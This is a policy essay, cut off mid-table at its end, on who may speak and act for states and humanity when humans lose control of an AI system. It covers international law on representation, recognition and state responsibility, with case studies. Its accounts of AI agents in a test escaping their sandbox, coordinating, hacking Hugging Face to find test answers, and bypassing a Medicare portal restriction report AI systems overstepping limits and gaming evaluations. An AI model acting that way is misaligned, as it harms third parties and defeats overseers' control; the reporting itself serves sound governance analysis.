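# Who May Speak and Act for States and Humanity When Control of an AI System Is Lost

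## AI loss-of-control events and the question of who may speak and act

In a loss-of-control event, humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Such a system can run on rented computers in many countries at once, so the people it harms may live far from the company that built it and the government that regulates that company. In a serious event, someone would have to warn other governments, negotiate with them, order data centres to shut down, and answer for the damage caused by the shutdown. No person or body has a settled mandate, meaning authority granted by law or by the people represented, to do this for everyone affected. This gap became a practical concern in July 2026, when AI agents being tested at one company broke into another company's systems.

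### What counts as losing control

The definition above follows the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announces a brief by 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. The test is practical because it does not require showing that the system has intentions, is more intelligent than people, or is permanently out of control. The most important word in the definition is "reliably". A company that discovers what its system has been doing only after nine days, and by luck, has lost control in this sense, even if it can then shut the system down.

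Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, collected other definitions, some narrower and some far wider. Under the Singapore Consensus, an expert statement of research priorities, humans have lost control only when they have no clear path to regaining it. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal counts any operation beyond the scope a system's designers intended as loss of control.

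Stix and colleagues concluded that there was no common definition of loss of control and proposed degrees of it instead. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They used economic damage as a proxy for both. A deviation, the mildest degree, causes some harm or inconvenience, is fairly easy to contain, and stays below the economic threshold that US authorities use for national-level events. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be; the case they have in mind is human extinction. They add that none of these boundaries is exact.

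The question of who may speak and act matters most in bounded loss of control, because two companies can resolve a deviation between themselves, and after human extinction nobody would be left to hold a mandate. In the first hours, nobody knows how much control has been lost, so rules for grave cases would also have to apply to events that turn out to be small. Small events are common, at least under a wide definition. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reports of them, counted 11.3 a day in the thirty days to 7 August 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. If governments could invoke an emergency power for each one, it would be in permanent use.

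"Event" may also be the wrong word. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, expects people to hand over tasks one at a time, each time for sensible reasons, until the humans with formal authority no longer have effective control. If he is right, much of the loss will happen through ordinary business decisions, and nobody will be able to identify a moment to declare an emergency. But gradual loss does not rule out sudden events, and the July incident had elements of both.

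### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The American company OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long chains of steps without a human directing each one. OpenAI had built the test environment to keep them off the open internet and had switched off some safeguards to see what they could do. The agents escaped the test environment and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

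Some OpenAI staff knew parts of this well before anyone knew all of it. According to OpenAI's technical report, around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the network. On-call staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had seized administrator rights on Artifactory, the server they fetched software packages from. The responders took the server offline, and the next day OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw. But the leaders of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with one another, or what that meant. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

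The breach of Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. The agents executed code on 41 of the production "workers" that process datasets, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped them without knowing whose agents they were. For the forensic work, the staff first tried commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked their requests. They then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that they could run on their own machines. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

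The next day OpenAI, whose agents had done the damage, contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, instead dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

The two companies made the connection more or less by accident. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's responders to agents that were taking over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on a third company's platform, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because an unknown attacker had taken them. That day OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

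OpenAI says it told Hugging Face on the day it worked out what had happened. By its account, the delay reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* was due to ignorance, not the concealment that the headline alone might suggest. That is not much more reassuring for a government that hopes to be warned. Shutting the models down took longer still. OpenAI blocked the evaluation on 20 July, stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and on 29 July shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

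OpenAI made many of the details public in late July and early August, in updates to its first statement and in its conference talk. On 26 August it published a 37-page report, which contained only a few new disclosures, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published a 91-page report the same day. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) based this second report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. They write that OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it. However, OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excluded the alerts of May and June and the week in which Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it. According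 to Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, outsiders still cannot see the agents' full transcripts, and the investigators themselves warned that their automated tools may overstate how far the agents coordinated.

The incident was contained and was not a global emergency. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents reached at Hugging Face was five datasets, apparently connected with the test itself. The incident looks like a deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues, although OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, calls it the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified from its models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes on the page for its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*,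 that stopping these agents does not demonstrate that humans will keep control of more capable ones.

Two private companies headquartered in the United States ran the response. Hugging Face informed law enforcement. In describing its initial response, OpenAI names lawyers, security consultants, outside researchers and the other companies involved, but no government. Official inquiries came later. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a number of state attorneys general, all of them American. They also object to talk of "rogue" agents because it draws attention away from what the company's managers decided. If people treat the agents as the actors, it also becomes less clear who must answer for them, and so whom an injured government should contact.

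That difficulty hardly arose in July. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said his company believed there had been "no malicious intent", as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports, and he was entitled to speak for his company. Schneier asks readers to imagine the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model, which he expects would be an international crisis. The code and the damage could be identical, but officials would argue about attribution, the legal rule that decides when conduct counts as a state's, and each side would need someone to argue for it.

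### Four questions in one sentence

Suppose a head of government announces during such a crisis, "On behalf of humanity, we have decided to shut the system down." The speaker is claiming to represent a state, to represent humanity, to have the right to decide for the people the shutdown will affect, and to have decided in a way those people ought to accept. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

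Representation means speaking or acting in the name of others, so that the words or acts count as theirs. A foreign minister with the necessary authority can promise on a state's behalf to close a data centre, but a professor from the same country cannot, however well the professor understands data centres. If two groups both claim to be the government, other states have to choose whose promise to accept. Recognition is the act by which states accept an entity as a state, or a group of people as a state's government. Credentials have a narrower use. They are documents that certify who represents a state within an international body.

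Speaking for humanity involves the same notion of representation, but without the laws that determine who represents a state. Humanity has no constitution or electorate, and there is no other party that could recognise its envoy. A scientist or an official may argue knowledgeably and in good faith for the interests of all people without having the authority to speak for humanity. Whether any body could acquire such a mandate is an open question, which the television announcement does not address.

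Authority is a right to decide for others that gives them a reason to comply. It differs from the ability to compel. A state with good hackers may be able to disable a data centre on another continent, but that does not mean the owners ought to have obeyed an order to close it. Authority also differs from expertise, since the engineer who knows which command would stop the system may have no right to give it. Finally, someone can have authority without being a representative, or the reverse. An ambassador can commit a state abroad without being able to give orders to a single company at home, and a regulator may be able to close a company but have no power to sign a treaty.

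People use "legitimate" in two senses, and the difference matters in an emergency. A body has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule or decide, and perceived legitimacy if those affected believe it does. A body with the right to order a shutdown will still fail if network operators in thirty countries think it is a front for one government. A popular leader may get instant obedience without having any right to it. Containment requires cooperation, so it depends on people believing that a body has the right to act, but a poll cannot settle whether they are correct. Legality differs from both, since an order can be lawful even if nobody had good reason to accept it.

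### The four-state example

The July incident tests these notions only lightly because it stayed between two companies in one country. The following hypothetical case is deliberately harder and will serve as the test from here on.

A developer, meaning the company or institution that trained the system, loses control of it. Copies of the system spread to data centres abroad. Four states matter most:

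| State | Position in the event | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| A | Has jurisdiction over the developer, which makes it the origin state | Can give orders to the developer but not to data centres abroad |
| B | Hosts copies of the system | Two groups each claim to be its government |
| C | Hosts copies of the system | Its government, which nobody disputes, denies that there is a problem |
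| D | Suffers the worst harm | Has no AI industry, so it has no developer to question and no model to switch off |

The clock runs as follows:

- Hour 0: the developer's staff detect that they can no longer stop the system.
- Hour 6: copies are running in States B and C.
- Hour 48: the system is causing harm in forty countries.

The quickest containment measure would also cut off cloud services in State D, disrupting any hospitals, banks and ministries there that depend on them. An affected state is any state in which the event, or a measure against it, causes harm. State D is therefore affected by both the AI system and the containment measure.

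The July incident does not show that an AI system could copy itself into foreign data centres, as the example supposes. The agents in July did much less, using outside services as relays and storage. If anything, the example is generous about how quickly people would understand what was happening. In July, nine days passed between the start of the breach and the developer and the victim realising that they were dealing with the same event, even though the two companies were on good terms. In the example, forty countries are suffering harm after two days, and some of their governments may be looking at failing networks without knowing that a developer in State A exists. The UN's experts say that even in ordinary times, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

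At hour 6 the government of State A knows the most, and it can at least command the developer. If it orders the cut-off at once, it decides for patients and depositors in State D who never gave it a mandate. It could telephone State D first, but the copies would multiply in the meantime, and State D's government could not consent for the other countries that the harm is about to reach. Its consent would also not give State A access to any data centre in B or C.

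## Who can speak for a state

If the government of State A telephones State D at hour 6, whether any agreement the two officials reach binds either state depends on who they are. International law has fairly settled rules on this, which judges and diplomats worked out in disputes over territory, nuclear tests and the names of cheeses. The rules help less when two people claim to be the foreign minister, or when nobody can be sure who is on the line.

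### Signing for a state

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers written agreements between states. Under Article 7, a person signing for a state normally produces "full powers", a document naming that person as the state's representative. The document isn't required if the negotiating states' practice or other circumstances show that they intended to do without it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers never need it, because their office is enough. An ambassador's office is enough only for agreeing the text of a treaty with the host country. State A's ambassador to State D could therefore agree the text of a shutdown plan with State D overnight, but would normally need full powers to sign it.

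Under Article 8, an act by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state confirms it afterwards. At Stresa in 1951, when several European states concluded a convention on cheese names, one delegate signed for both Norway and Sweden, although apparently only Norway had authorised him. Sweden confirmed his signature by ratifying the convention. The rule suits an emergency quite well, since duty officers can agree on a plan at three in the morning and their ministers can adopt it at eight. But the ministers can also refuse, and by then the other state may have relied on a non-binding promise for five hours.

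### Promises without a treaty

A state can also bind itself without a treaty, even orally. In July 1919 the Norwegian foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told the Danish envoy that his government would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to all of Greenland. Norway nevertheless occupied part of the east coast in 1931. In the Eastern Greenland case of 1933, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), held that Ihlen's answer bound Norway because he had given it as foreign minister, on behalf of his government, to a foreign diplomat, and on a subject within his field.

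Ihlen was answering a request, so lawyers still argue over whether his promise was unilateral or part of a bargain. The Nuclear Tests cases of 1974 are clearer on this point. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were under way, the French president and his ministers announced that the current round of atmospheric tests would be the last. The ICJ held that these statements bound France, even though France had addressed them to the world at large and asked for nothing in return.

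The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, drew ten guiding principles from cases like these. Any state can bind itself by a spoken or written declaration to one state or to all states. The speaker must have the power to commit the state, as a foreign minister does by virtue of office. The declaration must be clear and specific, and anyone in doubt about its scope should read it narrowly. The state cannot then withdraw the promise arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on the terms of the promise, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

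Suppose State A's president announces on television that State D will get twelve hours' notice before any cut-off of its cloud services. State D could hold State A to that promise, and its claim would be stronger once its hospitals had planned around it. If the harm spread much faster than expected, State A could argue that circumstances had changed. But the president could not create duties for State C by declaring that every data centre in the world must close. Under the ninth principle, a state's declaration binds other states only to the extent that they have clearly accepted it.

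Judges do not treat every remark by a president as a promise. In 1975 Mali's head of state told a journalist that his government would accept a ruling on its disputed border even if the line ran through Bamako, the capital. An ICJ chamber decided in 1986 that he had not meant to bind Mali. France's promise was also narrower than New Zealand had hoped. When France resumed testing underground in 1995, New Zealand went back to the ICJ, which dismissed the request because the earlier case had concerned tests in the atmosphere.

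Foreign officials can rely on a minister's statement without first checking whether the minister's national constitution authorized it. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent a note accepting Venezuela's sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. The note was later held void under Colombian law because he had lacked the authority to make such a commitment, but the International Law Commission records that Colombia has not challenged it internationally. Similarly, under the Vienna Convention, a state can escape a treaty on the ground that its representative broke domestic treaty-making rules only if the breach was obvious and the rule fundamental.

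### When two groups claim to be the government

All of this assumes that outsiders know who the foreign minister is, but in State B two people use the title. Other states then need a test for deciding which government to recognise, and they have never agreed on one.

One possible test is effective control, under which the government is whoever actually runs the country. The classic statement comes from an arbitration between Britain and Costa Rica. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917, governed for about two and a half years and left the country. His successors annulled an oil concession and dealings with the Royal Bank of Canada, and Britain brought a claim for the companies. Costa Rica objected that Britain had never recognised Tinoco's government. The sole arbitrator, US Chief Justice William Howard Taft, ruled in 1923 that the lack of recognition was not decisive. Tinoco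 had governed without serious opposition, so his acts could bind Costa Rica however he had come to power. The companies still lost most of what they wanted, because the concession had violated Tinoco's own constitution and the bank had known that it was supplying him with money to live on abroad.

A test based on control is attractive in an emergency because a promise to switch off machines is worth most from people who are able to do it. But Taft was judging events that had ended four years earlier. Officials in State A would have only hours to judge who controls State B, possibly while their networks were failing, and the answer might differ from one province to the next. The test would also give whoever wins a coup the authority to speak for the state.

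Carlos Tobar, a former foreign minister of Ecuador, had proposed nearly the opposite in 1907. He wanted states to withhold recognition from governments that took power by unconstitutional means, and US President Woodrow Wilson refused to recognise Tinoco on similar grounds. A test of constitutional origin ties the right to speak for a people to a choice the people made, and it reduces the incentive for coups. In the first forty-eight hours of an AI event, however, states applying this test might recognise a government in exile that has a strong legal case but controls no government buildings. Foreigners would also have to interpret a constitution that the two groups are probably already fighting over.

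Genaro Estrada, Mexico's foreign minister, considered it insulting for one government to pronounce on another's right to exist. In 1930 he announced that Mexico would decide only whether to keep or withdraw its diplomats. Britain adopted a comparable practice in 1980. The Estrada doctrine lets officials talk to whoever answers, which is very useful six hours after control of an AI system is lost, but someone still has to decide whose signature binds the state.

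In Britain that task fell to judges. In 1992 an English court had to decide who could claim the proceeds of a cargo of rice bought for Somalia, which rival factions had divided up. The judge asked whether the claimant was the constitutional government, how much of the country it administered and how stably, and what dealings Britain had with it. In marginal cases he would also have considered how many other states recognised it. He found that the self-declared interim government did not meet these criteria.

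British ministers later made an exception to their practice by recognising Juan Guaidó as interim president of Venezuela. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that judges had to accept this recognition in a dispute over nearly $2 billion of gold at the Bank of England. Guaidó never controlled Venezuela's ministries or army. Recognition may therefore settle who can give instructions to a foreign bank, and perhaps to a foreign cloud company, without giving that person control of anything inside the country.

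### Who holds the seat at the United Nations

Each state decides on recognition for itself. The UN has one seat per member in the General Assembly, so it needs a common procedure:

1. Before each annual session, a state's head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs credentials naming its delegates and sends them to the Secretary-General.
2. The Assembly appoints a Credentials Committee of nine member states. China, Russia and the United States sit on it in practice every year.
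3. The committee examines the papers, usually at one meeting late in the year, and accepts them, rejects them or postpones the question.
4. The Assembly decides whether to approve the committee's report. Until it does, a delegate whom another member has challenged keeps the seat provisionally, with full rights.

The UN Credentials Committee is lenient about paperwork when nobody objects. According to its *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2024), only 84 of the 193 members had sent formal credentials when it met that November. Another 106 had sent copies or letters, which the committee accepted on the understanding that the originals would follow, and Sierra Leone had sent nothing. For each of the other two members, Myanmar and Afghanistan, the committee had two letters naming different people, and it postponed both cases without a vote.

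The UN General Assembly tried to prepare for rival claims in December 1950, when governments in Beijing and Taipei both claimed to represent China. In the preamble to resolution 396(V), *Recognition by the United Nations of the Representation of a Member State* (1950), it expressed concern that UN organs might reach conflicting decisions. A draft in a UN committee report listed four tests: effective authority over the territory, the general consent of the population, the ability and willingness to meet the state's duties under the UN Charter, and respect for human rights.

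The final resolution, which the UN General Assembly adopted by 36 votes to 6 with 9 abstentions, contains none of the four tests. It asks members to consider each case in the light of the Charter's purposes and principles and the circumstances. It also recommends that other UN bodies take the Assembly's attitude into account, but adds that this attitude does not in itself affect any member's direct relations with the state concerned. This vague wording was probably needed to win a majority, and the four tests would not have produced easy answers anyway. Today's Taliban authorities, for example, would do well on the first test and badly on the fourth.

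Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in February 2021. Kyaw Moe Tun, the ambassador that government had appointed, stayed in New York and now supports the National Unity Government, which opposes the military. In September 2026 the military-backed government announced that it had revoked his status, and it wants to send a former colonel instead. On 2 December 2026 the UN again postponed its decision on who represents Myanmar, so he keeps the seat, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026).

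A postponement leaves the incumbent in place regardless of who has the better claim, and it spares the committee's members, who include the United States and China, a vote that would probably divide them. It does not amount to a public rejection of the military's attempts to gain legitimacy, although 191 civil society groups describe it that way in a statement included in Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026).

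Afghanistan's seat is in the same position. UN News' *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats* reported that the committee first deferred both cases in 2021. In September 2026 Naseer Ahmad Faiq, a diplomat of the republic that the Taliban overthrew in 2021, still spoke for Afghanistan at the UN. The Taliban's nominee, Suhail Shaheen, claims the seat because his government controls the whole country, according to Infobae's *Talibanes denuncian que su exclusión del asiento afgano en la ONU* (2026). Faiq told the Security Council that control of territory is not political legitimacy. The two men in effect disagree about whether effective control should determine who represents a state, and the committee has not had to decide. Faiq's role is also limited. Rahmati's *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year* (2026) reports that he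 gave no speech in the Assembly's annual debate.

The conflicting decisions that members feared in 1950 have also occurred. TRT World's *UN again blocks Myanmar military from taking UN seat* reports a campaigner's complaint that in December 2022 Kyaw Moe Tun sat in the General Assembly while Myanmar's place at the UN Human Rights Council stood empty. Earlier that year, the military's delegation had appeared for Myanmar at the ICJ in the Gambia's case over the Rohingya. The ICJ's November 2026 judgment that Myanmar had committed genocide bound the state, whichever group was speaking for it in New York.

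None of this could help State A at hour 6, because the committee meets once a year and has left these disputes open for five years or more. If it treated State B as it has treated Myanmar, State B's representative in New York might represent a group that could not reach the data centre by telephone.

### Taiwan and the World Health Organization

People can also be left out of an alert system because states disagree about the status of the place where they live. In 1971 the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, and the World Health Organization (WHO) did the same in 1972. Taiwan, which has its own elected government and about 23 million inhabitants, has not been a member since. From 2009 to 2016 it attended the WHO's annual assembly as an observer under the name "Chinese Taipei". The invitations stopped after Taiwan elected a president whom Beijing distrusted.

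The exclusion has never been total. A contact point at Taiwan's disease control agency exchanges messages with the WHO, and on 31 December 2019 the agency emailed the WHO about at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia in Wuhan. It said the patients were in isolation and asked for more information. Taiwan's government later presented the email as a warning that the disease might spread between people. The WHO replied that the email contained no such warning. That is correct on a plain reading, although a doctor might well have inferred that risk from the isolation.

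What happened to Taiwan's information afterwards matters more for an AI event. Taiwan's government complained that the WHO did not post Taiwan's reports on the restricted website where member states see one another's alerts. The WHO answered that the contact point in Taipei could read the site. If both accounts are accurate, Taiwan could receive warnings from the system but could not reliably use it to warn other states.

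An AI alert list could easily repeat this gap. If it admitted only UN members, it would exclude Taiwan's network operators, even if they had vital information. A list of technical contact points, with a written statement that inclusion implies nothing about statehood, would avoid most of the problem if Beijing tolerated it. The years from 2009 to 2016 suggest that Beijing sometimes will, but its consent depended on who governed in Taipei, which is a poor basis for an emergency service.

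### Phone calls, contradictions and forged messages

Suppose the head of State A's AI security agency phones a counterpart in State D and promises no cut-off before noon. A promise can be binding even if it is only spoken, but the speaker's rank might matter. In a 2006 case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, the ICJ observed that states increasingly authorise technical ministers, and even certain officials, to bind the state on matters within their own fields. It accepted that Rwanda's justice minister might have had such authority, but found her statement about withdrawing treaty reservations too vague to commit Rwanda.

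The call therefore binds State A only if State A had authorised the agency head to give such assurances, and the official in State D cannot tell whether it had. A sensible official would ask State A's foreign ministry for a short written confirmation and tell the hospitals to test their generators in the meantime. Much of what an agency head has to pass on is information rather than a promise. Anyone may report which network addresses the copies are using, and State D can check the report. An engineer in State C, whose government denies the problem, could also report the addresses, but could not consent on State C's behalf to foreign interference with its data centres.

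If the foreign minister and another minister contradict each other, the foreign minister has the stronger legal position. Suppose State A's foreign minister promises to wait until noon and its defence minister then announces an immediate cut-off. The foreign minister's promise binds the state without further proof of authority, and State D does not have to consider how State A's cabinet divides its work. But if the two ministers speak at the same time, State A's position is harder to call clear and specific, and a court would tend to read any promise narrowly. The head of government can resolve the contradiction with one statement. Until then, State D should prepare for the cut-off, since the defence ministry may control the people who would carry it out.

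A forged video does not bind a state, because the state never made the declaration, but others may act on it before they learn it is fake. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. It was crude, and he quickly answered it with a video of his own. In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and contacted three foreign ministers and other people through the messaging app Signal. A state that learns of such a fake has a legal reason to deny it quickly because, as the International Law Commission notes, silence can sometimes bind a state if others reasonably rely on that silence.

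Governments had ways to detect fake messages before they had software for it. They can send an embassy official in person, or hang up and call back on a number they exchanged beforehand. The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 carried text instead of voice, partly to avoid misunderstandings, and operators on both sides tested it around the clock. A digital signature is a faster way to verify a message. The sender signs the message with a secret key, and the receiver checks the signature with a public one. But a valid signature proves only that someone had the secret key. In July OpenAI's agents collected login credentials on the systems they broke into, so a foreign ministry would be wise to keep its signing key off any network that the AI system might reach. In State B, both groups may have taken a copy of the key when they split.

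### Reaching the data centre in State B

Suppose the group with an army controls the capital and the district with the data centre, while the elected group has gone abroad and holds the UN seat. At hour 6, State A needs somebody to isolate the machines. It can call the data centre's manager, or the army officer beside them, without recognising either group as the government, because recognition depends on what State A intends. Governments routinely talk to groups they do not recognise. Only Russia has recognised the Taliban as Afghanistan's government, yet several other countries maintain working relations with them, according to VOA's *Afghanistan marks 80 years at U.N. as Taliban are denied country’s seat*. UN nuclear inspectors deal with the Russian managers of the occupied Zaporizhzhia power plant in Ukraine without accepting Russia's claim to it.

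Common Article 3 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions is a useful model. It sets minimum rules for civil wars, encourages the parties to make special agreements, and provides that none of this affects their legal status. State A could put a similar sentence at the top of every message to State B and send the same request to both groups.

A working contact can give State A information and carry out a shutdown, which is most of what State A needs on the first day, but cannot so easily give it permission. State A needs State B's consent to disable the machines remotely, and an army officer's agreement is weak evidence of that consent while another group claims to be the government. The group abroad may consent at once, since it loses nothing by doing so and consenting makes it look like a government. Agreement from both would be the strongest position available, though an imperfect one, because neither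 can prove that it speaks for State B.

The officer may also refuse to touch the machines until State A recognises his side. If State A agreed at hour 6, it could regret the decision for years, since withdrawing recognition is awkward and other armed groups would learn that seizing a data centre can win recognition. It would do better to offer something that doesn't require deciding who the government is, such as technicians, replacement equipment or a promise to restore service. If he still refused, State A might turn to the company that owns the machines, which may be able to shut them down from another country.

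## What an AI company may say and promise

In the four-state example, governments will want to hear from the company that owns the data centre in State B and from the developer in State A, which probably knows more than anyone else about what is running there. A minister under pressure may treat whichever executive answers the phone as the person in charge.

### Knowledge, power and mandate

A developer does not gain a mandate to speak for anyone else by knowing how its system behaves or being able to stop it. It may know how the system behaves because it has the logs and the engineers, and it may be able to stop the system by cancelling accounts, ending a training run or shutting down servers.

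The developer's chief executive can speak for the company. She can promise State D that the company will hand over its logs, block the copies' accounts and pay for some of the damage. National law will determine whether State D can enforce the promise. She cannot promise that State A's government will delay the cut-off.

The ICJ dealt with a similar point in 1952. In 1933, Iran had signed an oil concession with the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, in which the British government held most of the shares. After Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, Britain argued that the concession was also an agreement between the two governments. The judges found that it was only a contract between Iran and a foreign company, and that Britain was not a party to it. A developer with no government shareholder would have an even weaker claim to commit State A.

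Once the copies are on machines that other companies own, the developer may also have no practical power over them, even if it can still describe them precisely.

### When a company's conduct becomes the state's

A company cannot make promises for its home state, but the state may still be responsible for what the company does. The International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility set out when conduct is attributed to a state. States have never turned the Articles into a treaty, but courts rely on them widely. A private company's conduct is not normally attributed to the state, and four of the Articles matter most for the exceptions.

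Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, courts and the army. These include State A's AI security agency but not the developer.

Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that guards prisoners. If State A's law allowed the developer to order cloud providers to disconnect their customers in an emergency, those orders would be acts of State A. Under Article 7, this would be true even if the developer exceeded its powers.

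Under Article 8, what people do on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, counts as the state's conduct. The ICJ reads this strictly. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels, but it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States because there was no proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. By that standard, subsidising the developer or buying its models would not make State A responsible for the system's escape. But if State A's security agency told the developer to break into the copies in State C, the break-in would be State A's act.

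Under Article 11, private conduct becomes a state's act when the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. The ICJ did not treat the militants' seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979 as Iran's act, but it held that the continuing occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved it and announced that it would go on. Similarly, if the developer disabled machines abroad on its own initiative and State A's president then endorsed the operation as State A's own, State A would probably have adopted it, but merely praising the engineers would not be enough.

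State A is therefore more likely to be responsible for the response than for the escape. For that reason, its officials may prefer that the developer break into foreign machines without asking them first. The developer's staff would then risk prosecution in State C.

The rules are also hard to apply to systems that exceed their instructions. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to private people does not generally take on the risk that those people will carry them out unlawfully. If State A lawfully asked the developer to test how well a model could attack computers, and the model then attacked a hospital in State D, State A could argue that it had never asked for the attack. State D would have to show that State A effectively controlled the test. Lawyers also have wider doubts about this body of law. *State Responsibility in Crisis* (Allinson,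 2026) introduces a symposium that grew out of a workshop in Bristol on whether the law of state responsibility still works.

### The duty not to let territory be used for harm

Even if the escape is not State A's act, State A may have broken a separate duty. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The ICJ could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it still held Albania responsible, because Albania kept a close watch on the channel, must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. The judges said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. They thought Albania had enough time, almost two hours, to warn the ships.

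Two hours is a useful comparison for State A, where the developer loses control at hour 0 and copies are running abroad at hour 6. But the duty depends on what the state knows. The developer's knowledge is not automatically State A's, because the developer is not an organ of the state. The ICJ also refused to presume that a state knows about everything on its territory, although it accepted indirect evidence of knowledge. Once the developer calls the security agency, State A knows, and it should warn the others and do what it reasonably can to stop the harm, though it does not have to guarantee success.

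A government that never asks its AI developers for information may therefore have fewer obligations than one that does. Some lawyers argue that a state must also take reasonable steps to find out, but governments disagree about whether, and how far, the duty applies to computer networks. A UN expert group included a version of it among its voluntary norms in 2015, but states including Israel and New Zealand have doubted whether a binding rule exists.

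### The Australian Medicare case

In 2026 Australia depended on a foreign company, OpenAI, to warn it about an AI agent's unauthorized access to a government portal. OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. One agent requested information from a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. When the request failed, the agent bypassed the restriction and opened non-public files. They held aggregate statistics, and officials do not believe the agent reached anyone's medical records.

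The sequence was as follows:

- 18 June: the agent gained access. It was already 19 June in Australia.
- 12 August: by this date OpenAI had logged the incident, which it found while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face breach.
- 10 September: OpenAI emailed a publicly available address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- 6 October: OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney.

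Australia thus heard nothing for twelve weeks, although OpenAI knew what had happened for at least four of them. The news then took another nine days to get through the government to the prime minister's office, according to documents tabled in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thought it better to inform people even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Any company would be tempted to wait for the same reason, especially in a grave and confusing event. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

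Apparently no one had a clear legal duty to tell Australia. Published accounts do not suggest that US officials had instructed OpenAI to enter the portal, so the access was probably not an act of the United States. Nor do they suggest that the US government knew about it before Australia did, and a claim based on Corfu Channel would require that knowledge. Australia had no mandatory reporting regime for AI-related cyber incidents, though its government is now considering one, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in New York. Altman could answer for his company, but he could not commit the United States to warn Australia next time.

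The harm in this case was small, and OpenAI eventually came forward on its own. It has now told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and it is checking tests back to November 2025 for more. A private company is in effect running an international warning service on its own timetable, while State D has forty-eight hours.

### What the law makes developers report

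Several laws now require some developers to report incidents, but each was written for the authorities of one jurisdiction.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Duty to tell foreign governments |
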